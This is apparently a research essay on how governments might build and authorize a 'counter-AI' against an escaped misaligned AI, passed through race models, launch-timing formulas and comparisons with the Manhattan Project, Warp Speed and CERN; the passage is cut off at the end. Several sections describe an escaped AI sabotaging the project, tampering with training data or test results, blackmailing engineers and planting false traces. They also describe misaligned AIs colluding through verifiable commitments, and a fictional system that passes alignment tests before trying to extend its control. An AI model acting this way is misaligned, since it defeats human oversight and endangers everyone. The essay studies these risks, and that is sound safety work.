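Critch and his critics were arguing about how to prevent future misaligned AI when most governments were not worried about it. An escape that governments recognized would remove the critics' best point, since officials would no longer need persuading that such a thing could happen, though they might still disagree about how bad it was. Another commenter observed that a shock can change political actors' priorities and helps those who have already prepared, but doesn't make political actors smarter. The commenter gave the example of COVID-19, when rapid vaccine approval would have been much easier for someone who already had factories, trial designs and contacts at the regulator.

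A project aimed at an escaped AI would also frighten other developers less than a plan to destroy their hardware. Some fear would remain, because a state that owned a successful counter-AI could later turn it on its rivals. This is a reason to share control of it. Bengio gives a related reason, that everyone could be in danger if one democracy held the most advanced AI and its political system then broke down.

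The practical case for acting jointly is stronger still. An escaped AI can copy itself across borders without permission, but Bengio notes that deploying a defense may require several governments to cooperate. If one country released a counter-AI into another's networks, the second country might mistake it for a cyberattack and respond accordingly. If even a few governments kept the counter-AI out, the escaped AI could survive on networks in their countries.

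Secrecy becomes more important after an escape, which complicates Critch's approach. He wanted developers to win over outsiders by showing them evidence, which the escaped AI might also see. Bengio expects rogue AIs to come mostly from the latest published research, so unpublished advances might give defenders an edge. Each new partner would bring more people and computers through which the AI could learn about those advances.

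A counter-AI project would also have less time than a pivotal process, which is safer partly because it is gradual. The escaped AI would have no coalition to hold together. An introduction to AI safety that Max Ra commented on lists stealing, lying and not having to coordinate different human actors among the advantages of out-of-control AGIs.

Governments could reduce the conflict by sharing only some parts of the work. Many of them could agree on which networks to open, and supply chips or run detection tools at home, without seeing how the counter-AI worked. A few isolated teams could build it. The other governments would have to accept software they couldn't inspect, which would be hard for those that already distrust the builders. Even so, this arrangement seems more promising than either a lone national project or a large open one.

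### Catching up

By the time the project begins, the escaped AI has had time to spread and to collect money, stolen passwords and perhaps human helpers. Whether the project can overtake it depends on how fast each side improves after that.

As a rough illustration, suppose the escaped AI is twice as capable as the counter-AI, by some measure, when the project starts. If the escaped AI's capability doubles every six months and the counter-AI's doubles every three, the counter-AI catches up after six months. If containment stops the escaped AI from improving, the counter-AI catches up after three. If both improve at the same rate, it never catches up. Real capability is not a single number, and the escaped AI could use those months to hide better, but the example shows why slowing the escaped AI can be as valuable as speeding up the project.

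A counter-AI project can start from existing frontier models and use far more compute than the escaped AI, which may be unable to train a better successor while scattered across stolen machines. The escaped AI may also be unwilling to train one, because a more capable successor might not share its goals. Without a successor, it could still get better software, learn from experience or run more copies.

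A major weakness of the project is that the escaped AI would have strong reasons to sabotage it. The AI might break into the project's computers and delete its work, or steal the counter-AI's weights and practice against it. It could blackmail or bribe engineers. It might also plant false traces so that investigators spent weeks cleaning machines it had never infected. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper by Los Alamos researchers, warns that AI could generate disinformation to hide who carried out an attack. The escaped AI might use the same method to persuade one member of the coalition that another was secretly protecting it or had built it.

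Undetected tampering would be worse than open sabotage. The builders could restart a training run that the escaped AI had destroyed, but if it altered the training data or test results, they might finish on schedule and release a counter-AI that ignored certain copies of the escaped AI. Isolated machines would help, as would model weights saved before the escape, if somebody had recorded digital fingerprints of the files to show that nobody had changed them since. But fingerprints can't reveal a fault that was already there when they were recorded, and the builders might not know exactly when the AI escaped.

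The escaped AI might also try to win over the counter-AI. Yudkowsky argues that plans to play superintelligences against each other fail once those systems can reason reliably about each other's code. In one of his examples, a misaligned AI designs microscopic machines and a second misaligned AI checks the design on humans' behalf. The designer can commit to giving the checker half the universe if it approves the design. Humans can't join the bargain because they can't verify such commitments. Current models may be far from able to make deals like this, and an aligned counter-AI would have no reason to accept one. But a counter-AI that only appeared aligned might accept, because it could have more in common with the escaped AI than with its builders.

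Even a well-aligned counter-AI might not stay aligned. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI may not remain aligned when it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. If a restriction is causing the counter-AI to lose, its builders will be tempted to remove that restriction, and they will probably have less time to test each new version than they had for the last.

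### Why didn't someone align the first one?

One objection is that there is little reason to expect an emergency project to build an aligned AI when the first developer failed to. That developer presumably wanted its AI to be aligned, and had skilled staff and more time than an emergency project would get. If people knew how to build an aligned AI quickly, the first one would not have been misaligned.

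Yudkowsky says that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. On this view, builders today lack the necessary knowledge, and a larger budget would not supply it by the deadline. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the builders' good intentions don't help either, because an AI doesn't pick up its preferences from the people around it.

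The objection is strong, but it depends on the second project having the same task, priorities and information as the first developer, and each of these points can be disputed.

A counter-AI could be built for one job, whereas the first developer probably wanted a general system that could do almost anything for millions of customers. A commenter on Critch's essay argued that a potentially dangerous AI should be only as capable as its work requires, just as a phone app should have only the permissions it needs. One suggestion was to remove computer code from its training data.

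That works well for a program that recognizes suspicious traffic, but a hunter needs code because it has to break into computers. Yudkowsky also argues that abilities generalize, so nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. A hunter that can break into machines held by the escaped AI can also break into hospital computers. A narrow assignment may not produce narrow behavior, either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that an AGI assigned to cyber defense might read its mandate broadly and attack any system it considered potentially hostile. The reply is convincing for tools that advise people, but much less so for the autonomous hunter.

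A government project could spend more on checking its AI, bring together experts who normally work for rival companies, and avoid the pressure to launch a product before competitors do. Avoiding that pressure matters if the first system escaped because its developer was careless. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* includes a fictional case of this kind, in which an AI called LogiCore-7 passes its alignment tests and its makers deploy it under intense commercial pressure. Routine checks miss its first attempts to extend its own control, but separate monitoring systems catch it before it can take over.

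If the failure came from a gap in the science, money would help less. The Los Alamos researchers point out that AI agents make it easy to try thousands of solutions to a hard problem, provided that people can check each answer with little effort. Finding a software vulnerability often meets that condition, because an attack either works or doesn't. Alignment generally doesn't meet it, because a misaligned system may behave well for as long as someone is testing it. A well-funded project might therefore get much better at hacking in a month but little better at predicting what its counter-AI would do. The deadline would also bring back some of the haste that public funding was supposed to remove.

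The project could have a captured copy of the escaped AI, a system known to be misaligned, which the first developer lacked. Engineers could test detection tools on it, study how it hides, and compare it with earlier versions to find out when the misalignment began. The copy would still provide real information, although the escaped copies might have changed since the capture and the captured one might mislead the people studying it.

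The captured copy is less useful for aligning the counter-AI. Learning to recognize one misaligned system doesn't show that another is aligned. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only when a system has a real opportunity to overpower its creators, and a stronger counter-AI might have an opportunity that the captured copy never had.

The captured copy exposes a limit in Yudkowsky's argument. He attributes most of the danger to having to succeed on the first critical try, because failure kills everyone and nobody learns from it. In this scenario, people have survived the failure and can study it. That could mean the AI wasn't powerful enough for the try to be critical, or that the disaster isn't over yet. In the first case, governments could learn from the failure when they try again, and might not need to build anything as powerful as a superintelligence.

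Together, the replies justify work on detection and analysis, even if it is rushed, but they don't justify building a general counter-AI stronger than the escaped system.

### Prevention and hardening

Some writers think the only sound plan is to avoid ever needing a counter-AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a strategy based on defensive technology works only if alignment is fairly easy and defenses arrive quickly enough to keep up with new weapons. It says that alignment could be very difficult and that defense is unlikely to stay ahead of offense in every important domain.

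*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would ban any training run using more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that measure training compute. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10^23. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Running nonstop at full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the higher limit, so a developer could not easily do so in secret. An escaped AI confined to a small hidden cluster would have the same difficulty.

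The treaty would also restrict a counter-AI. Its drafters want to presume that unauthorized training beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence, and the limits have no exception for defensive projects. A technical body would authorize training, but either the United States or China could veto its decisions. If the treaty had worked for ten years, a counter-AI project would have no recent frontier model to adapt, although any escaped AI would probably be weaker too.

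Bengio thinks regulation is necessary but expects it to be imperfect, because some countries will have weak rules and some developers will ignore them. He therefore concludes that humanity needs a "Plan B". Writers who favor prevention alone can answer that Plan B might produce what they are trying to prevent. That is a good argument against building a powerful defensive AI in advance, but it is very little help to a government deciding what to do after an escape, when prevention has already failed.

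Societal hardening, which means making the world harder to attack, is useful before and after an AI escapes. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* recommends overlapping protections, including better cybersecurity, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and physical protection of power grids. Many of these need no advanced AI, so they add little risk of a second misaligned system, and they also help against human attackers. But they take years to install. The paper also rates biology as strongly favoring the attacker.

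Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that cybersecurity, global coordination and resilience would be enough. He considers extreme alternatives, including forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI and relying on friendly AGIs that would not let people correct them. A government that relied on such an AGI would have no remedy if it had misjudged the system. Stronger defences may well fail against a superintelligence, but against a weaker escaped AI they could give people the months that a counter-AI project needs, or make the project unnecessary.

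## Models of when to launch a rushed system

A few extra months help a counter-AI project only if its builders use them to make the system safer and still launch while the escaped AI can be stopped. Builders could feel pressure to launch too soon if other states are building counter-AIs or the escaped AI is growing stronger. Researchers have modeled similar pressures on companies and states racing to build the first advanced AI. Those models do not include an AI that has already escaped, so their results need some adjustment.

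### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

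A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts safety a little improves its chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, these effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and µ is how much capability matters relative to cutting corners. If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Safety therefore increases with µ and falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

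A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. For µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
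| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving enmity reduces the five-team figures to 20, 44 and 45 percent.

The effects of more teams and more information both have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams can make the race safer, because weak teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Public information can be safer than private information when µ and enmity are both low. In this model, total ignorance is never more dangerous than having information, but real teams could hardly avoid knowing their own abilities.

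Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extended the model to a race between two states where luck also matters. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead is very likely to decide the winner. When luck matters more, each state gains less by cutting corners against a close rival.

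### Several states with rival counter-AIs

If five states each started a counter-AI project, most would probably adapt similar models, perhaps the same openly released one. Their capabilities would then be close, so skipping a few weeks of testing might decide who finished first. Armstrong and colleagues' main practical advice on the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. This favors one multinational project over five national ones, especially since working together might also reduce enmity.

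Some experimental evidence supports the idea that rivalry itself makes people careless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and brought a larger immediate reward, but the player who chose it built up a risk of up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. The results suggest that early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk, can lead people to choose unsafe development. A game between two participants is weak evidence about governments, but governments in an emergency would have all these motives.

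Several assumptions of *Racing to the Precipice* fail once an AI has escaped. In the model, the teams lose nothing if they all work slowly and carefully. In an emergency, they could all agree to slow down and still lose to the escaped AI. Complete safety could therefore be the wrong choice even if there were only one project.

The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but states with rival counter-AIs might release several. If five states each released a system with an independent 80 percent chance of being safe, all five would be safe only about a third of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined a version in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk. They found that both states then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. The safety level can fall by about half if the two states'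 precautions matter equally, enmity is near its maximum and neither state knows its capability.

Enmity between states might be lower than in an ordinary AI race, because every state would benefit if any of them defeated the escaped AI. However, they might still fear what the winner would do next.

The advice about information carries over least reliably. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another afterward. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. They found that a high shared risk can make restraint the better choice for both firms. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they found that if each firm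 learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. But when trust is moderate, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

These newer models are probably closer to the situation of states running counter-AI projects, which would watch and respond to one another. They support some form of mutual inspection, even though the older model implies that states are safer knowing less about each other's progress. The kind of information shared also matters, because a warning that a training method has produced a deceptive system could help every project, while a progress report might only help the others decide how much testing to skip.

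### The best month to launch

A single joint project would have no rival projects, but it would still face the escaped AI. The following model of the project's launch decision is original to this report and uses invented inputs.

The escaped AI becomes unstoppable at a rate of λ per month. The chance that people can still stop it after t months is e^(−λt), so λ = 0.05 means a risk of about 5 percent in the first month. The counter-AI becomes more likely to be aligned as its builders work on it. After t months, the chance is

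p(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ),

where τ measures how slow the work is. It is 63 percent after τ months and 86 percent after twice as long. If an aligned counter-AI always wins as long as the escaped AI is still stoppable, the chance of success from launching at month t is

S(t) = e^(−λt) · p(t).

Another month of work is worthwhile as long as it raises p by a larger proportion than the proportion by which e^(−λt) falls. The two are equal at

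t* = τ · ln(1 + 1/(λτ)),

which is the best time to launch. At that time, p equals 1/(1 + λτ).

With τ = 12 months, the results for a slower and a faster escaped AI are:

| | Slower AI (λ = 0.05) | Faster AI (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Best launch time | 11.8 months | 4.2 months |
| Chance that the counter-AI is aligned | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Chance of success | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Against the faster AI, the best available plan is to launch a counter-AI that is more likely to be misaligned than aligned. This is true whenever λ is greater than 1/τ. It would take more than eight months before the counter-AI was probably aligned, and by then the escaped AI would probably have become unstoppable.

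The formula is a special case of the simplest timing model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom asked how long to delay launching a superintelligence when safety research gradually reduces its risk but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. His model gives the same t* if the initial risk is 100 percent, nobody dies after a successful launch, and λ replaces the ordinary death rate. He found that very slow safety progress usually favors an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Slow progress does not favor an immediate launch here, because a counter-AI launched on the first day has no chance of being aligned. A project that started with a fairly trustworthy model would be closer to Bostrom's usual case and might do best to launch almost at once.

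### What authorization costs

Suppose governments negotiate for three months before they let anyone start work. This delays every step by three months, which multiplies the chance of success by e^(−3λ). That factor is 0.86 for the slower AI and 0.55 for the faster one, so the chance of success falls from 0.35 to 0.30 against the slower AI and from 0.13 to 0.07 against the faster one.

Three months of negotiations may not reduce the chance of success if the builders work during them. In both examples the best launch time is more than three months away, so governments could reach agreement before the counter-AI was ready. Even if negotiations began only at t*, continued safety work would make up for much of the delay, and the probability of success would be 0.34 against the slower AI and 0.11 against the faster one.

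Gan (2026) similarly concluded in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a pause in ordinary AI development only exposes people to the existing AI for longer if nobody learns anything about safety during it. In Gan's main scenario, learning during a pause is about twice as fast as usual if capability researchers' computing power is moved to safety work, and half as fast as usual if all the power goes to customers.

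Governments can therefore secure legitimacy most easily by approving the counter-AI's construction separately from its release. They could let an isolated team start immediately, then use the following months to agree on who may inspect the system, which networks it may enter and who can stop it. They would have to settle most of this before seeing the finished system, and some might refuse to commit that early. Approving construction could also create momentum that makes it difficult to refuse release later.

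Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have the actual system to study, which is a reason to save some time for the end. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, p would stay low while the team built the counter-AI and then rise quickly. A month of checks just before release might be worth more than several months of preparation, provided that the escaped AI was not about to become unstoppable.

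### The choice not to launch

Governments could also decide never to launch. Suppose humanity has a chance q, when they decide, of recovering without a counter-AI, perhaps by closing data centers and cleaning infected machines. A misaligned counter-AI would destroy that chance. Launching is then right only if p(t) is greater than q.

Against the faster AI, p is 0.29 at the best launch time, so launching would be a mistake if q, the chance that people recover without the counter-AI, were 40 percent. If q were only 5 percent, a counter-AI with a 10 percent chance of being aligned would satisfy p(t) > q. Satisfying that condition is necessary but not enough to justify launching, because another month of work might improve the odds.

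The condition is less strict if people could survive the counter-AI's failure. If they have a chance r of recovering after releasing a misaligned counter-AI, launching is better than never launching when p is greater than (q − r)/(1 − r). With q = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. Restricting what the counter-AI can do might therefore be worthwhile even if that made it somewhat less likely to win, because its failure could do less damage.

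The condition also shows a danger in letting each state decide for itself. If several states had counter-AIs of similar quality but different estimates of q, the most pessimistic state would have the strongest reason to launch, and everyone would bear the consequences. If the states decided jointly, they could at least compare estimates before anyone acted, though the builders might exaggerate p or understate q to get their system approved.

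### What the model leaves out

An aligned counter-AI might lose, and if it won only half the time, every success figure above would halve and p would have to be greater than 2q to justify a launch. The model also treats the counter-AI as a single release, but a project could deploy detection tools in the first week and hold back anything more autonomous.

The rate λ would not stay constant. Containment might lower it, while a theft of chips might suddenly raise it. Containment could also increase τ, because a shutdown would slow the project too.

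More money would probably reduce τ, but perhaps not by much. In Gan's scenario, a company that moves all its computing power to safety research has 20 times as much for that work but learns only about 2.7 times as fast. The 2.7 figure comes from an assumption about diminishing returns, not a measurement.

Bostrom models a policy in which developers launch sooner if safety tests go well and later if they go badly. It does better than a launch date fixed in advance because it uses the test results. For a counter-AI, this advantage depends on whether the tests can detect misalignment and whether officials would act on a bad result.

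Above all, nobody would know λ, τ or q. If officials assumed the slower AI and waited 11.8 months, but faced the faster one, their chance of success would be 0.06 instead of 0.13. If they made the opposite mistake and launched after 4.2 months, their chance would be 0.24 instead of 0.35. They might learn something about λ by tracking the escaped AI's spread, but an AI that hid well could seem to have stopped growing.

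As for τ, Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. This makes it risky to promise both a deadline and a maximum level of danger. In Gan's scenario, developers have 30 months to halve the danger almost six times, which takes at least 17 months at the assumed rate of progress. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, developers cannot keep both promises. An emergency project would have less time and no earlier counter-AI from which to estimate its rate of progress. To estimate q, officials would have to predict how well people could recover from a kind of disaster that has never happened.

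## What past crash programs and joint laboratories show

Nobody knows how fast governments could build a counter-AI, but they have rushed other difficult projects. The Manhattan Project went from a presidential note to a nuclear explosion in three and a half years. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's COVID-19 vaccine program, had an authorized vaccine seven months after its announcement. People often cite CERN, which was not a crash program, as proof that states can own a large scientific project together, and its early years show how long that took to arrange.

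| | Manhattan Project | CERN | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorized it | President Roosevelt, in secret | Twelve European governments, by treaty | The Trump administration, with money from Congress |
| Decision to result | January 1942 to July 1945 | October 1952 to November 1959 | May to December 2020 |
| Cost | About $1.9 billion through 1945 | Members paid according to national income | About $18 billion by late 2020 |
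| Who shared control | The United States and Britain, with a Canadian on the joint committee | Member states, with one vote each | The US government and its contractors |
| How they limited failure | Several production methods, safety calculations, a desert test | A smaller accelerator of proven design | Several vaccines, large trials, power to halt use |

### Who gave permission

President Franklin Roosevelt approved the bomb in stages. In October 1941, he told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, to move quickly on research but get permission before starting production. Bush sent him an encouraging scientific review in late November. Roosevelt replied on January 19, 1942, with a handwritten note that began "V. B. OK" and suggested that Bush keep the report in his own safe, according to Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010). The Department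 of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* treats this note as the tentative go-ahead.

Bush had already appointed program chiefs and put an engineer in charge of planning pilot plants. Five men controlled broad policy: Bush, the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff and the president of Harvard. Congress learned almost nothing, though one or two key senators agreed to what a historian quoted in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* calls a blank check.

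CERN's founders worked in public and needed far more signatures. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949, and the American physicist Isidor Rabi won UNESCO's support for regional laboratories in June 1950. European governments set up a provisional council in 1952, and twelve of them signed the convention in 1953 (CERN Bulletin, *1954*, 2014). It came into force on September 29, 1954, almost five years after de Broglie's proposal.

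The treaty delayed the work less than those dates suggest. According to CERN's *Origins*, the provisional council chose Geneva as the site and decided to build a large accelerator in October 1952, nearly two years before the permanent organization existed. Governments negotiating over a counter-AI could also make such decisions before their permanent organization exists, provided that somebody had the authority to spend money in the meantime.

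The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020. The health and defense departments ran it under existing powers, with emergency money Congress had already approved, so the program needed no treaty or new law. Much of its speed came from having this authority in place.

### How long the work took

The usual starting dates make both crash programs look faster than they were. Roosevelt first approved uranium research in October 1939, more than two years before his note to Bush. Before the pandemic, researchers had spent years learning to make vaccines from messenger RNA and studying the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, two months before Warp Speed began, and Warp Speed spent its seven months testing and manufacturing vaccines that had mostly been developed already.

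The bomb also arrived later than its supporters had predicted. In July 1941, Britain's MAUD Committee estimated that one could be ready in about two years. Bush told Roosevelt in March 1942 that a bomb was possible in 1944. The first test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. A more cautious American committee, which had frustrated Bush by expecting no bomb before 1945, was right.

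A similar delay could be disastrous for a counter-AI project, especially if officials had put off painful shutdowns because they thought help was coming.

### Several methods at once

In May 1942, the scientists leading the atomic bomb project had four ways to make the explosive material. Three separated the useful form of uranium from the rest, and the fourth made plutonium in a reactor. They couldn't tell which was best, so they recommended pushing all four toward full production. General Leslie Groves, who took command that September, accepted that the schedule might require less than the usual scientific caution. By mid-November, the project had dropped one method, the centrifuge, because its parts kept failing.

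Warp Speed did much the same with vaccines. It mainly backed six candidates, two from each of three technologies, and paid companies to manufacture doses while the trials were still running. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have lost the money it spent on those doses. By the end of 2020, regulators had authorized two of the six, Pfizer's and Moderna's. Pfizer had paid for its own development but had a federal contract to sell 100 million doses if the vaccine worked.

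Early manufacturing did not ensure quick vaccination. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of the year, but only about 3 million had received a shot by then. The doses existed, but local health departments and hospitals had trouble administering them.

A counter-AI project could adopt parts of this approach by training several candidate systems in isolation and discarding the ones that failed. While testing continued, governments could arrange access to networks and set up the machines that would run the counter-AI, much as Warp Speed built factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The rejected systems would be harder to dispose of than rejected vaccines, because a capable hacking model that fails its safety tests is still dangerous if someone steals its weights.

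### What the money bought

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending at $1.89 billion through December 1945. About 84 percent went to the production sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, got less than 4 percent.

Monthly figures for Manhattan Project spending in the official history of the US atomic program add up to about $1.7 billion through July 1945, the month of the Trinity test. Some accounts say the project had spent $2.2 billion by then, which appears to be too high, since the monthly figures do not reach that total until the end of 1946.

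The workforce grew just as quickly. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that contractor employment rose from almost nothing in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 in June 1944. Because so many people quit or lost their jobs, about half a million had worked on the project by August 1945. Construction crews at Hanford turned over at an average of 20 percent a month. No more than a couple of thousand people worked at Los Alamos and its related sites at any one time.

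A counter-AI project would need far fewer people, but it might divide its budget in a similar way, with most going to compute and a small share to the researchers who decide how to use it. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) worked out what such a budget could buy. They put the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 0.4 percent of US economic output, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025.

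Their main spending calculation uses the Apollo moon program instead, which peaked at twice that share, or $244 billion a year. Three years at that level would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 floating-point operations. When they assumed that one project took over most of the AI chips in the United States, they got about 3 × 10^29. Their headline estimate is 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

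Putting the Manhattan Project figure into the spending formula gives about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 3,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. This estimate is high because it assumes three years of spending at the peak rate, which the real project approached only in 1944.

Epoch AI does not appear to have updated the estimate, but private spending has since made the comparison out of date. In another Epoch AI analysis, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026) found that investment in AI infrastructure was about 0.8 percent of US output in the first quarter of 2026, which matches Apollo's peak and is twice the Manhattan Project's. Goldman Sachs, using a different measure, expects just under $600 billion of AI investment in the United States in 2026.

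A government could spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project and still spend less than the AI industry. It would gain more by taking control of chips that already exist. Berg and Ho estimate that combining the country's AI compute would give the largest project four to five times the compute it would otherwise have.

Even unlimited compute would not remove the delay. In the launch-timing model's example of a fast-growing escaped AI, the best launch date came after about four months. A 100-day training run would use up most of that time, and developers usually need smaller trial runs first.

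### Britain's veto over the bomb

The American and British governments both had a formal say in the Manhattan Project, though people usually remember it as American. British scientists had done important early work, but Britain couldn't afford the production plants while fighting for survival and reluctantly accepted American leadership. Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill set out the terms in Quebec on August 19, 1943.

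In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943, full text at Atomic Archive), the United States and Britain promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other. They also agreed not to use it against anyone else, or give third parties information about it, without each other's consent.

They also created a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian. It approved the work program, divided up scarce materials and settled disputes about the agreement. Its members and their technical advisers could share everything with one another, and scientists working on the same problems could exchange results. For the design and operation of large plants, which took most of the money, the partners would share only what the committee approved case by case. Britain therefore had a weaker claim to knowledge about the plants than to the other information.

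Britain consented to any use of the atomic bomb against Japan with very little discussion. In late April 1945, its military representative in Washington, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, warned London that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill initialed the approval on July 1. It set no limit on targets or the number of bombs. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that Wilson passed it on at the Pentagon on July 4, twelve days before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, and that the committee "took note" of it.

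Historians have often treated Britain's consent to the use of the atomic bomb as a rubber stamp, arguing that Britain was too weak to object. In *Britain and Hiroshima*, Hymans (2009) puts more of the blame on Churchill, who kept the project so secret that hardly anyone in London could form an opinion. When John Anderson, the official in charge of the British atomic effort, asked to inform more ministers, Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

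Churchill's three main advisers on the bomb all had reservations about how the Americans might use it. One of them, Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to the US secretary of war on his own initiative and raised the idea of giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Hymans shows convincingly that the British government was less united than its consent implied. It is much less clear that a refusal would have stopped the bombing, because Britain never refused.

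In a counter-AI project, a partner's right to refuse release could be just as ineffective if only its head of government knew about the system. Several people in each partner government would need to see the test results early enough to object. That would make leaks more likely, and the bomb project had serious leaks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union, and so did some of the Americans there.

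### How the partnership broke down

The Quebec Agreement's only purpose was to finish the bomb as soon as possible, and it left the postwar period vague. Britain agreed to accept whatever commercial benefits the US president considered fair. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes what happened next.

In November 1945, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain then asked for help with building its own plutonium reactors. President Harry Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science and had never meant to promise plant designs. American officials also worried that a new agreement would have to go on a public register at the United Nations, where it might disrupt talks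 on international control of atomic weapons. In August 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which, Brown notes, made communicating restricted atomic data punishable by death.

Britain still had uranium, and an interim deal in 1946 gave it half of all newly available ore. This was more than it could use, while the American bomb program was running short. By late 1947, Britain had about 3,200 tons, and the Americans reopened negotiations largely to obtain it. Two senators had also found out about the consent clause. According to Forrestal, in *Memorandum of Conversation*, they thought Canada had a veto too, which it did not.

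The British delegation arrived with orders not to give up any of the ore stockpile. In January 1948, Britain agreed to give up most of it, along with two years of production from the Belgian Congo, and the partners ended the Quebec Agreement. Lovett told a congressional committee that the "embarrassing political provisions" were gone and said of information sharing, "We stand to learn more than we give" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948).

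Britain's veto lasted less than four and a half years, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. The partners had agreed on who could use the weapon during the war, but not on who would own the knowledge afterward. Partners in a counter-AI project would face the question of ownership as soon as they won, because the winning system might be the most powerful AI in the world. If they had not settled who would keep the weights, or whether anyone would, any partner left out would have good reason to build its own system.

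### What CERN's treaty bought

CERN's members could not easily shut one another out, because they owned the laboratory together. Its founding convention gave each state one vote on the governing council and required each to pay according to its national income. The convention also barred military work and required the laboratory to make its results public. West Germany joined as an equal within a decade of the war, alongside several countries that Germany had occupied.

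Ownership gave the members a more secure benefit than the promise of information Britain received at Quebec. A French or Danish physicist could use the accelerator itself, and no single parliament could withdraw that right.

It is hard to say how much of the trust came from the treaty, because the project also suited governments that wanted to show they could cooperate. Shells and Pebbles' historical essay *CERN* (2025) calls the laboratory a "foundational myth" of European science diplomacy. It traces the laboratory's symbolic importance partly to the politics of European integration and to the shadow that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had cast over nuclear physics.

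CERN also had time to be careful. Its main accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, focused the particle beam by a method that nobody had used in a large machine. The laboratory also built a smaller accelerator of established design, which started in 1957 and gave physicists a machine to use in the meantime. The Proton Synchrotron started in November 1959, seven years after the decision to build it and ten years after de Broglie's proposal.

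A counter-AI project could copy CERN's voting, cost sharing and neutral site, but not its openness, because it would have to keep secrets from the escaped AI. The ban on military work did much to make CERN harmless to its neighbors, but a system that breaks into computers could never be harmless in that way.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

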